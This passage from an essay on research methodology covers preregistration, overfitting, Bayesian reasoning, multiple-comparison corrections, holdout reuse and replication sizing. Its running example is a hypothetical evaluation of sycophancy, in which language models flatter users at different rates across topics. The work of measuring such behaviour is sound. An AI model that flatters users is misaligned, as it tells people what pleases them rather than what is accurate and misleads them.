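Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), offer a different explanation. A hypothesis overfits when it captures the accidents of one sample along with any real pattern, so it describes old data well and new data badly. Suppose B's true rate of flattery were 28% in every topic. With 25 questions per topic, the lowest of the eight observed rates would still average about 15%. A researcher who built a theory around that topic would be explaining noise, and the rate would probably return to about 28% on new questions. Adding exceptions to the theory makes the overfitting worse. "B flatters less on medical questions, except those about diet, unless the user sounds worried" may fit the 200 answers very well because each exception removes a few cases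 that contradicted the theory.

An early date is reassuring because a team can't have fitted its hypothesis to answers that didn't exist yet. But Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to existing data, is a defective method only when researchers fail to guard against overfitting. If the second team had looked for patterns in half of the questions and kept the other half aside, or had used a statistical method that penalises complicated explanations, much of the first team's advantage would disappear.

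Overfitting and severity concern different parts of a study, and a team can register either part without the other. Ledgerwood, in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, points out that registering a theoretical prediction clarifies how researchers arrived at the hypothesis, while registering an analysis plan clarifies how they produced the evidence. The sycophancy team might register exactly how it will compare all eight topics, with a correction for eight tests, without predicting which will be lowest. This would control its error rate even though the medical hypothesis came from the data. A team that registered only "B will flatter less on medical questions" could not have invented the hypothesis after seeing the results, but it could still choose among measures, exclusions and graders until the results matched its prediction.

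In his 2021 preprint, *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén argues that scientists who accommodate data, fitting a hypothesis to results they already have, are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated those results. Someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make the data fit, while someone who is accommodating data can adjust the hypothesis instead. This point about motives is fair, but it should matter least where outsiders can rerun the models and compare the answers, as they often can in AI evaluations.

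### What a Bayesian would ask

Bayesians start with a prior, the probability that a hypothesis is true before anyone sees the data, and revise it according to how much better the hypothesis explains the data than its rivals do. Many accept the likelihood principle, under which only the data that actually occurred count as evidence. Under this principle, it makes no difference when someone thought of the hypothesis or whether a team stopped collecting data because the result had become significant. Mayo sees a tension between this view and the popular demand for registration, both of which several prominent Bayesians support.

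The date a comparison was specified can still matter to a Bayesian. A team that predicts a medical effect usually has a reason, such as a developer's published training policy, and that reason raises the prior. Without one, there is no more reason to expect an effect in medicine than in any other topic. The date is also evidence about what the team left out. A Bayesian who saw every measure and every attempt could weigh them all, but most papers report only some.

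Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023), in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, use Bayes' formula to show how the pieces combine. For a significant result, it gives

probability that the effect is real = (prior × power) / [prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate].

With power at 80%, the results are as follows.

| Prior probability | False-positive rate | Probability that a significant effect is real |
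|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 94% |
| 50% | 25% | 76% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% |
| 5% | 25% | 14% |

The last two rows can be worked out from 1,000 hypotheses with a 5% prior. Fifty are true, and the tests detect 40 of them. The other 950 are false, and about 48 of those come out significant, so 40 of about 88 significant results are real. If selection raises the false-positive rate to 25%, there are about 238 false positives alongside the same 40 true ones. Five or six independent attempts at the usual threshold produce a rate of about 25%.

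The calculation leaves out the rise in power from making several attempts, which give a true effect more chances to appear. Even with 100% power, though, the last figure would be only 17%. The formula also treats an effect as either absent or exactly as large as the power calculation assumed. Mayo objected in *Glymour at the PSA* (2016) that these two possibilities don't cover everything that might be true. If the real effect were half the assumed size, power would be about 29%, and the 46% would become 23%. The prior is a judgement, and two sensible people may differ on it tenfold.

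A further simplification is that the formula treats every significant result alike, whether p is 0.049 or 0.0001. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) recommends working from the observed result instead, by multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the effect is real than if it is absent. Take an effect of the size that gives 80% power, which on average lies 2.8 standard errors from zero. A result z standard errors from zero in the expected direction then has a Bayes factor of

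e^(2.8z − 3.92).

| p-value | Bayes factor | Probability of a real effect, prior 50% | Probability of a real effect, prior 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 83% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 13 | 93% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 199 | 99.5% | 91% |

If the first team's reasons justified a prior of 50%, it could be fairly confident that the effect in medicine is real. The second team should still consider a real effect slightly less likely than not. The paper also advises researchers to register their prior odds, anticipated effect size and threshold, because almost any finding seems likely in hindsight.

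Peikert and colleagues argue that the main purpose of registration is to remove readers' uncertainty about a team's false-positive rate, even when it reveals a flexible analysis. Their argument therefore applies to exploratory studies as well. Without registration, a reader often can't tell whether the rate was 5% or 25%. Someone who thinks the two equally likely has to use the average, 15%, and a significant result for a hypothesis with a 5% prior probability then leaves a 22% chance that the hypothesis is true. For an honest team that ran one test, the figure should be 46%, but readers can't distinguish that team from one that ran six.

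### What the critics say

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that the discussion should start with how well the statistical model represents the theory, because how much we can learn from a test depends on that. Registering a plan, in their view, doesn't improve a weak theory. For example, the idea that models flatter people because training rewards approval leaves open whether flattery should be rarer in medicine and whether to measure it in percentage points or odds. A registered test of "less flattery on medical questions" could therefore succeed or fail without much affecting the theory.

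Wagenmakers replied in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, which quotes the paper's earlier title. He agreed with almost all of the paper's main arguments but not with that title. He wrote that in a perfect world, strong theory would limit the choice of analysis, or Bayesian robots would update their beliefs on fully reported data, but that in the real world even astrophysicists need a barrier between the analyst and the data. This partly answers Mayo's charge of inconsistency, because Wagenmakers is a Bayesian who wants registration as protection against human bias. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends preregistration as harm reduction. That seems right for AI evaluation, because a plan helps most when theories are too loose to dictate the analysis and researchers have many choices to make, as is often the case in this field.

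Berna Devezer, one of the two critics behind the retraction in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also led the team that wrote *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021). The paper argues that using the same data twice does not by itself invalidate a test. The ordinary t-test uses the data to estimate both the mean and the spread, and it is valid because its inventor worked out the right distribution for that procedure. Researchers can also validly test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, as long as the calculation accounts for how they chose the hypothesis.

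Devezer and colleagues simulated a million tests of two populations with no difference between them. In each, they looked at which sample had the larger median and then tested whether that sample's population had larger values. False positives occurred at twice the nominal rate when they ignored having used the data to choose the test's direction. Accounting for that choice made the rate correct, even though the test was still unplanned. A third set of tests followed a fixed plan that assumed normally distributed data, and these had the wrong error rate when the data had another distribution.

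Critics also complain that nobody has formally defined "exploratory" and "confirmatory". People use "confirmatory" for any formal significance test, any registered test, or any test that keeps its promised error rate, so a study may be confirmatory in one sense but not another. The criticism is sound, and the second and third meanings are especially easy to confuse, but the distinction can be useful without a formal definition. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025), which deals with studies that compare statistical methods, recommends that researchers acknowledge the distinction and register the confirmatory parts.

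In practice, the bigger difficulty with the statistical remedy is that a researcher has to know the rule that produced a choice to correct for it. "Pick the larger sample" is a rule, but people find most unplanned effects by scrolling through the transcripts until something looks odd, which isn't one.

Mark Rubin, a psychologist, argues that readers don't need to know a study's history to judge its findings. In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020), he reviews 17 claimed benefits of registration and concludes that researchers can provide the same assurance by giving clear reasons for their analysis, sharing their data and code, and checking that the result holds under other reasonable analyses. Anyone who opened the sycophancy team's data would see eight topics and could ask why the paper mentions only one.

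Rubin is right about choices that leave a trace in the data, but a prompt that the team dropped after a pilot may leave none. Rubin answers that deleting data is fraud, and that a fraudster could also fake a registration. But many honest people who would never fake a registration throw away pilot runs without thinking of them as data.

Rubin also disputes how critics count tests. He borrows a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link to acne and find one only for green. If they claim that jelly beans of any colour cause acne, they have had 20 chances to find a link and need to correct for that. If they claim only that green ones do, Rubin thinks the ordinary 5% threshold is fine, even if they never mention the other 19 colours. He contrasts a woman who takes a pregnancy test and a drug test and reports only the pregnancy test with one who takes 100 pregnancy tests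 and reports only the single positive. The omission undermines only the second woman's claim.

He would therefore reject the 15% calculated above for a claim about medicine alone, and Bayes' formula partly supports him. If every colour has a 5% prior probability of being harmful and every test has 80% power, 46% of the significant colours are really harmful, whether the scientists test one colour or 20. The figure is lower if the scientists had no reason to suspect green, and concealing the other colours they tested would hide the best sign of that.

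Readers of the medical result should therefore count the same search against the team only once. Looking through eight topics is a reason for a low prior. If the team had tried three measures and two grading prompts on the medical questions, that would be like repeating the pregnancy test and a reason to raise the false-positive rate.

In a later paper, *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* (2024), Rubin grants that registration may help people judge severity in Mayo's sense but denies that it helps with Karl Popper's. Popper measured the severity of a test by dividing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If we would expect a result only 10% of the time, and the hypothesis makes it 80% likely, the severity is 8, regardless of when the hypothesis was proposed. Popper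 relied on researchers' rivals, who would be glad to refute them, to counter their biases. That works well when rivals can see what happened, but they can't criticise an attempt they have never heard of.

Rubin adds that we cannot assess even Mayo's kind of severity if researchers may depart from their plans for good reasons, because we do not know how often they would have done so with different data. This is a weakness of the slogan that a registration is "a plan, not a prison", but it mainly affects the revised analysis. If a team always reports the registered result next to the revised one, the registered result keeps its original error rate, and readers can judge how much the change altered the result.

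Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, go further and argue that an unplanned test can be better than a planned one in a particular case. They imagine a researcher who registers a comparison of men's and women's self-esteem on a five-item questionnaire, then discovers that a badly worded item has made the questionnaire unreliable. Dropping the item gives a different answer from the registered analysis. They rightly think readers should trust the unplanned analysis. The researcher chose to drop the item after checking whether the five items agreed with one another, which is a separate question from whether men scored higher than women. The sycophancy team was in a similar position when it dropped 12 questions in which the user was right.

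Some of Rubin and Donkin's other arguments seem plausible but are weaker. They suggest that a public plan may make researchers cling to their first idea, but acknowledge that their evidence for this comes from general psychology and not from studies of scientists. They also suggest that readers may mistake a lucky guess for a good theory, but acknowledge that they can't estimate the size of this effect.

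Rubin and Donkin also argue that a hypothesis cannot overfit a result if the researcher deduces it from existing theory, even when the result prompted the deduction. But a motivated person can deduce nearly anything. If B had flattered people more on medical questions, the team could have explained that worried users get more reassurance. Rubin and Donkin reply that readers should compare the quality of the explanations. This is good advice, but a clever explanation is hard to resist once we know the result. They even defend writing "as predicted" about a deduction made after seeing the result, arguing that scientists use "predict" to mean "deduce", though few readers would understand the phrase that way.

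### What should raise or lower belief

The size of a finding relative to its standard error is the easiest thing to check. The medical difference is about 2.3 standard errors from zero. A search through 32 comparisons would produce a difference at least that large by chance about half the time. For a difference of five standard errors, that chance is below one in a thousand, even after 1,000 comparisons. But a biased grading model can also produce a large difference.

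A reader should ask how many other comparisons the team could have made, including those it never tested but would have reported if they had stood out. If the paper doesn't include this information, it is safer to assume the team searched fairly widely.

A theory makes an unplanned finding more believable if it existed before the result and the opposite result would have counted against it. One test is to write an explanation for the opposite result. If that takes five minutes and the explanation sounds just as good, the theory should hardly change the prior. The statistician I. J. Good used the word "kinkus" for a pattern with almost no prior chance of having an explanation, and large sets of transcripts contain many such patterns.

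Agreement across outcomes is stronger evidence the more independent the outcomes are. If B's flattery on medical questions is also rated less severe, that adds little, since the graders read the same transcripts. A similar gap in a model from another developer would add more. A separate check is whether different analyses of the same data agree. As the Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* points out, if equally justifiable analyses disagree, the data can't answer the question, and registering one of those analyses would only create false confidence. An unplanned finding passes this minimum check if it holds under every reasonable rule for refusals and exclusions.

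Publishing data and code lets sceptics try alternative analyses, and a team takes some risk of embarrassment by doing so. A release deserves more credit when it includes failed pilots and discarded prompts.

It also matters who chose the comparison and what that person had seen. If a colleague who had read the questions but none of the answers suggested looking at medicine, the choice couldn't have depended on the result, and the comparison is nearly as good as a planned one. If the person who chose it had already seen the results for each topic and needed something to publish, the p-value is much weaker evidence.

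*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond when a user tries to talk them out of an answer, lets readers follow part of this history. The researchers had registered two hypotheses comparing a signal read from the model's internal activity with the confidence the model states in words. The first was that the signal would better predict whether the model's answer was correct after the persuasion. It did so by 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The second was that persuasion would raise stated confidence but not the confidence estimated from the signal. Stated confidence fell by 0.17 instead. The researchers then noticed that their measures were responding to different parts of the user's message, and built the paper around that observation.

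The researchers report both failures and label everything exploratory except two later registered studies. Readers therefore know that the researchers came up with the main idea after the original ones had failed, which is a reason for a modest prior. Their openness about this is a reason to trust the rest of their account. But readers can't learn from the labels how many other patterns the researchers considered before settling on this one.

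## Testing an unplanned effect on the same data and on new data

A team that can't say exactly how it found an effect can't correct for the specific search it made, but it can correct for the widest search it might have made, or test the effect on data it didn't use in the search. Reanalysing the old data takes fewer resources, but any faults in the original study remain.

### Covering every comparison among the conditions

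The statistician Henry Scheffé devised a correction for people who choose a comparison after seeing the data. It covers every contrast, meaning any weighted sum of the condition averages whose weights add up to zero. In the sycophancy study, A's fall has the weights 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the average fall has ½, −½, ½ and −½. There are infinitely many others. NIST's *Scheffe's method* gives the threshold as

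√[(r − 1) × F],

where r is the number of conditions. F is the value that the usual overall test, which asks whether all the conditions are equal, exceeds 5% of the time when they are. With four conditions and hundreds of runs, F is about 2.6 and the threshold is √(3 × 2.6) = 2.80, compared with 1.96 for a single planned comparison.

In the worked example with fresh questions, the 10-point fall in model A had a z of 2.32, which is statistically significant if the team planned that comparison. If the team picked it from the results, it is not significant, because the Scheffé interval, 10 ± 2.80 × 4.30, runs from −2 to 22 points and includes zero.

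The method works because the overall test limits how large any contrast's test statistic can be. In *Multiple Comparisons*, lecture notes from the University of Chicago, Huang proves that the limit is √((r − 1)F), where F is the study's own F statistic. So a contrast can give a false positive only if the overall test does too. In the example the limit is about 2.5, so the team knows before trying any comparison among its four conditions that none can pass.

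If the team would only ever have compared pairs, it can use Tukey's method, which has a threshold of 2.57 here. The team would have to be sure that it would never have tested the average over both models or the difference of differences, since neither is a comparison between a pair. A's fall doesn't reach this threshold either. For the medical finding, a Bonferroni correction for comparing each of eight topics with the rest gives a threshold of 2.73, and Scheffé's method for every contrast among the eight topics gives 3.75. The finding is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, so it reaches neither threshold.

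Improving the study design can help more than using a less strict correction. When the team asked A the same questions with and without the warning, the standard error of the 10-point fall was 2.9 points instead of 4.3. That makes z about 3.4, which passes Scheffé's test even if nobody planned the comparison.

Scheffé's guarantee applies to one outcome. If the team also chose among three outcomes, it would need a threshold of about 3.2. The method does not adjust for choices among exclusion rules or grading prompts.

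### Picking favourites from a list

Researchers exploring data often pick a few related results to follow up, expecting some to be false. Methods that control the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the significant results) allow some false positives, but their guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps only some of the results. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) presents a method that lets researchers choose any set of hypotheses after seeing the data, then calculate the largest number of false positives that set is likely to contain.

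Suppose the questions covered only three topics, and tests of the warning's effect gave p = 0.004 for medicine, 0.06 for law and 0.06 for finance. For every group of topics, the team tests the hypothesis that the warning has no effect on any topic in that group. Fisher's method, which combines independent p-values, gives these results.

| Group of topics | p |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.004 |
| Law | 0.06 |
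| Finance | 0.06 |
| Medicine and law, or medicine and finance | 0.002 |
| Law and finance | 0.02 |
| All three | 0.001 |

Under closed testing, the team concludes that the warning has an effect in at least one field in a group only if the test is significant for that group and for every larger group that contains it. Medicine passes alone, while law and finance pass only as a pair, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the warning has an effect in medicine and in at least one of the other two. Holm's method would have found only the effect in medicine.

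The team may choose freely because the procedure can go wrong only if one particular test gives a false positive, the test of the group of all topics in which the warning really is useless. That happens at most 5% of the time, so the chance of an error is at most 5% whatever the team selects.

The hypotheses must form a finite list that the team could have written before seeing the data. Topics meet this condition, but something odd that a person noticed in the transcripts may not. The number of groups in the calculation also grows quickly, from 255 for eight topics to about 69 billion for 36 comparisons, so long lists need mathematical shortcuts. Goeman and Solari (2012) acknowledge this problem in their *Rejoinder to "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*.

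### Holding some data back

A team can avoid most of these corrections by setting aside half its questions before anyone looks at the answers. It explores the other half however it likes, writes down one comparison, and tests that comparison once on the questions it set aside. The split has to be by question, because if answers to the same question end up in both halves, the test will partly repeat the exploration.

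Holding back some of the questions reduces statistical power. A comparison with 80% power on all the questions has about 51% on half of them. It is also too late to hold questions back once somebody has scrolled through the whole set, as happened with the medical finding.

Few teams test a hypothesis only once. They check the held-back data, revise the hypothesis and check again, until they are fitting the held-back data too. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to keep using the same data by limiting how much the analyst learns from each check. In its algorithm, Thresholdout, the analyst explores a training set and submits a quantity to verify, such as a model's accuracy. If the training set and the held-back set roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they don't, the algorithm returns the held-back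 set's average with random noise added.

The number of quantities the analyst can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-back set, provided that the number of disagreements grows no faster than the square of that size. Because these are growth rates rather than counts, the method is more promising for a benchmark with tens of thousands of items than for one with a hundred. It assumes that the items are independent draws from one population. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes an alternative that can test a wider range of hypotheses.

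A simpler result from Dwork and colleagues suits small studies better. Suppose a program holds the data and gives the team only yes-or-no answers, such as whether a difference exceeds 5 points. Five answers can form at most 2⁵ = 32 different sequences, so they can lead the team to at most 32 different next tests. If the team runs its chosen test at a threshold of 0.05/32 = 0.0016, the test's false-positive rate stays at or below 5%, however the team chose it. The team must see nothing of the data beyond these answers, because reading even one transcript reveals far more than one bit.

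### Running every defensible analysis

Researchers sometimes run all the reasonable analyses of one dataset and report every result, which they call a multiverse analysis or a specification curve. With three rules for refusals, two grading prompts, two rules for exclusions and two scales, the sycophancy team would have 24 analyses. The team should report which of them show the medical difference. If all 24 do, the difference doesn't depend on any of those choices.

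Agreement among the analyses is weak evidence because they all use the same answers. If B happened to flatter less on these 30 medical questions, most of the 24 analyses will show it. The team can get a p-value for the whole search by shuffling the topic labels among the questions thousands of times, running all the analyses for all eight topics on each shuffled set, and counting how often the strongest result is stronger than the strongest one in the real data. This p-value is valid if the search includes everything the team would have tried.

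Thomas and colleagues object that researchers choose which robustness checks to run and report, so they can pick favourable ones. Stability across hand-picked checks does not limit the error rate across all the analyses they could have run. This is a good argument against treating a table of robustness checks as proof, but the table still helps readers who can see that it includes the obvious alternatives.

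Reanalyzing the same data cannot correct a grader that scores caution as honesty, or account for pilot runs that somebody deleted. It also cannot make 30 medical questions representative of medicine if one person wrote them in an afternoon. The team needs new data to address these problems.

### How many runs a repeat needs

As calculated earlier, the sycophancy team would need about 1,640 runs per condition, instead of its 200, for 80% power to detect a 6-point difference of differences. If the true difference is 3 points, the team would need four times as many, about 6,600 per condition or 26,000 in all.

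The smaller figure should be taken seriously because effects that attract attention tend to shrink on new data. With 200 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 points, so only an estimate beyond 12 points is significant. If the true difference is 3 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least four times too large. Assuming the same standard error, the results for different true values are as follows.

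| True difference (points) | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 15 | 4.9 times |
| 6 | 16% | 15 | 2.5 times |
| 12 | 50% | 17 | 1.4 times |
| 17 | 79% | 19 | 1.1 times |

The true difference rises almost sixfold from the top row to the bottom, but the average significant estimate rises only from 15 to 19 points, so in a study this small, a significant estimate is a poor measure of the effect's size. When the true difference is 3 points, about 9% of significant estimates have the wrong sign.

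Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the figure in the last column the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, and call an estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the exaggeration always grows as power falls. They also prove that among significant results, 95% confidence intervals contain the true effect less than 95% of the time whenever power is 50% or lower. In the top row of the table, about 59% of these intervals contain it.

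Researchers who ignore this can make a true effect look false. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a small trial that finds a hazard ratio of 0.65, meaning that the drug appears to cut the rate of deaths or other events by 35%. The researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. But the true ratio is 0.92, the second trial detects no effect, and everyone concludes that the first result failed to replicate. On the logarithmic scale used for these calculations, the true effect is about a fifth as large as the estimate, so the second trial needed roughly 27 times as many patients. The sycophancy team would make the same mistake if it planned its repeat around a lucky 15-point estimate. It would use about 260 runs per condition and have a 9% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference.

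Van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, used the main results of more than 40,000 medical trials to estimate the chance that an exact repeat of a trial would be significant in the same direction.

| p-value of the original trial | Chance that an exact repeat is significant |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.03 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 44% |
| 0.005 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 64% |

To have 80% power, a repeat of a trial that found p = 0.05 needs over 16 times the original sample, and a repeat of one that found p = 0.005 needs at least 3.5 times. Yet the original estimate at p = 0.05 has the right sign 93% of the time, so a failed repeat often means that the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. These figures come from the primary outcomes of medical trials and may not hold for AI evaluations. An effect that someone picked from dozens in a set of transcripts will probably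 replicate less reliably.

The usual formula for the sample size of a repeat, given in *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values*, takes the original estimate at face value, so it does not allow for the exaggeration. For 80% power, the repeat needs (2.8/z)² times the original sample, where z is the original z-statistic. For A's fall, with z = 2.32, the repeat needs 1.5 times the original sample. Some replication projects first cut the original estimate by a quarter or a half, and halving it multiplies the required sample by four. The project in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* aimed for 90% power to detect two thirds of each original effect, and its samples averaged 3.5 times the originals. Under the same rule, the 6-point difference would require about 4,950 runs per condition.

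A team with some idea of how large such effects usually are can shrink the estimate by a calculated amount. If true effects in the field centre on zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimate has standard error s, the best guess at the true effect is

estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose the effects of warnings typically differ between models by about 5 points (τ = 5). An estimate of 13 points with a standard error of 6.1 then shrinks to 13 × 25/(25 + 37.7), or about 5 points. van Zwet and Cator show that the shrunken estimate, unlike the raw one, stays nearly unbiased when researchers look only at large results, as long as τ is right.

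Choosing τ is the hard part. Gelman and Carlin similarly say that the biggest challenge in their calculations is finding a plausible effect size from outside the study. They recommended making the calculations both before and after collecting data. Lakens (2025) notes with surprise, in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, that Gelman now says he would not use the method in practice and values it mainly for its rhetorical force. A team without a credible τ can instead make the study large enough to detect the smallest effect that would change anyone's decision.

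The medical finding takes fewer questions to test. If B really flatters users on 10% of medical questions and 31% of others, 54 new questions of each kind give 80% power. If the true gap is half as wide, the team needs about 270 of each for the same power.

### What counts as new data

A psychologist who repeats a study recruits new people. Evaluators have to decide what should be new, and each choice tests a different claim.

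| What the team changes | Claim it tests | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same configuration at temperature zero) | The published output can be reproduced | Everything that misled the team the first time |
| Fresh samples from the same prompts | The result was not luck in how the model chose its words | Peculiarities of these questions |
| New questions | B flatters less on medical questions of this kind | A quirk of the system prompt or the grader |
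| New wording for the prompts | The effect doesn't depend on one phrasing | Something peculiar to model B |
| New models | The effect is common among models | Faults shared by every run, such as a biased grader |

Rerunning the same configuration mostly reproduces the published result, including any luck or selection behind it, so it can be mistaken for a successful replication.

Fresh samples can also mislead by making the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose the team asks B every question ten times and the rates stay the same, with 30 sycophantic answers out of 300 on medical questions and 530 out of 1,700 on the others. If the team treats all 2,000 answers as independent, the p-value falls from 0.02 to less than one in a trillion. But there are still only 30 medical questions. If several of them happen to contain absurd opinions that no model would endorse, B will correct those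 opinions every time, and the team will learn nothing more about how B handles medical questions in general.

The medical finding needs to be tested on new questions. Someone who doesn't know the earlier result for each question should write them to the same instructions, or the team should draw them at random from a larger pool. The team should register the single comparison between medicine and the rest before B answers any of the new questions. Using a different grader, or having people rate a sample, would help rule out that the original grader scores B's medical answers higher because of their style.

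Repeating the test with new questions, wording and model all at once would give very convincing evidence if the effect still appeared, but if it disappeared, nobody would know which change was responsible. A team that can run only one repeat should change whatever its claim is supposed to generalise over.

### Registering a study for the next model

New models have a special advantage, which is that nobody can try prompts on a model that doesn't exist. Thomas and colleagues built a protocol around this:

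1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register all of them, along with a rule that specifies which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to appear.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

An outsider should be able to apply the eligibility rule to any new release, so the rule might name the model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a maximum rate of invalid outputs. It should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family. Otherwise the researchers could reject an inconvenient model as "not really comparable" and wait for another.

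To evaluate the protocol, they ran the 11 configurations of the peer-review and calorie tasks described earlier on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, released between August 2025 and May 2026. Neither task had a true effect. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it also produced one on the next model that gave usable answers. If it did not, the protocol would have blocked the p-hack.

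| Task | False effects | Blocked by the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Calories | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Most of these results are retrospective, since 14 of the models already existed when the researchers registered their plan on 25 March 2026. The registered test used the first eligible model released after that, xAI's Grok 4.20, which came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced false effects on the model before it. Six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20, the only one in the review task and five of the six in the calorie task. The five later models were exploratory follow-ups. Six out of seven is encouraging, but a 95% interval for that proportion is about 49% to 97%.

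The percentages mean different things in the two tasks. In the calorie task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) produced a false effect. After a false effect on one model, the next model showed one 27% of the time, so the first result was almost no help in predicting the second, as we would expect if most false effects were noise. In this task, the protocol blocked false effects just as any new, independent data would have. Random guessing crosses the 53% threshold about 31% of the time, so a second round of guesses would "block" 69% of the successes from the first.

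The review task is a harder test because, although false effects appeared in only 12% of usable combinations, 26% of them carried over to the next model. Four of the six that carried over came from prompts that showed the model ten reviews at a time. Those prompts misled Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then Claude Opus 4.6, then Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled up to 13% of the reviews as AI-written. Testing on a new model therefore protects well against chance effects, but less well against prompts that mislead models in general.

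Thomas and colleagues also considered researchers who might try to get a false effect past the protocol by registering the configuration that produced the largest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of these attempts, and at least 50% when the researcher considered only one company's models, though some of the single-company results rest on very few cases. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate forms, which makes it harder to register many configurations privately and reveal only the one that worked.

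Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration produced a false effect under at least one configuration. On Grok 4.20, two configurations that had looked harmless on the previous model each put the later day's food lower in 58% of pairs, and a researcher who was free to search would have found them. The wait for a new model is also short. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited 14.5 days on average (median 10.3).

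### When a real effect disappears in the next model

Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the protocol lets true effects through, since a protocol that rejected every finding would block every p-hack. They resampled the calorie data so that the later day was lower in a set share of pairs, from 55% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points. At each level they drew 500 datasets and measured how often an effect detected with one model was also detected with the next. For comparison, they measured how often it was detected again with the same model on resampled pairs. The two rates were similar, with overlapping confidence intervals at every level, and they concluded that switching models caused no detectable loss of statistical power.

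Overlapping intervals don't establish that two rates are equal, so a modest loss remains possible. A bigger limitation is the kind of effect they tested. Whether someone ate less on the second day is a fact about the food diary, so any model that can estimate calories should find it. The protocol suits studies like this, in which researchers use the model as a measuring instrument to learn about something else.

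In an evaluation, the effect is usually specific to the model tested. If B flatters users less on medical questions because of how its developer trained it, the next model from another company may not. The registered test would then fail even though the finding about B was correct. Suppose half of all models share B's tendency and the study has 80% power to detect it in those that do. A test on the next model would confirm the finding only about 40% of the time, or slightly more counting false positives. Testing only models from B's developer would help, but the developer may have changed its training.

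A team can register two tests of the medical finding, one on B and one on the next eligible model, both with the same new questions. If only B shows the effect, the results support the claim about B but cast doubt on the claim about models in general. A claim that the two models differ would need its own registered test. If neither model shows the effect, and the study was large enough to detect one half the original size, the medical finding was probably due to chance. The team should test B promptly, since its developer may withdraw it.

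A single new model is a sample of one if the claim is about models in general. The team could register the next five eligible releases and report how many show the effect and how much its size varies. Five releases would take two or three months at the pace seen in the study.
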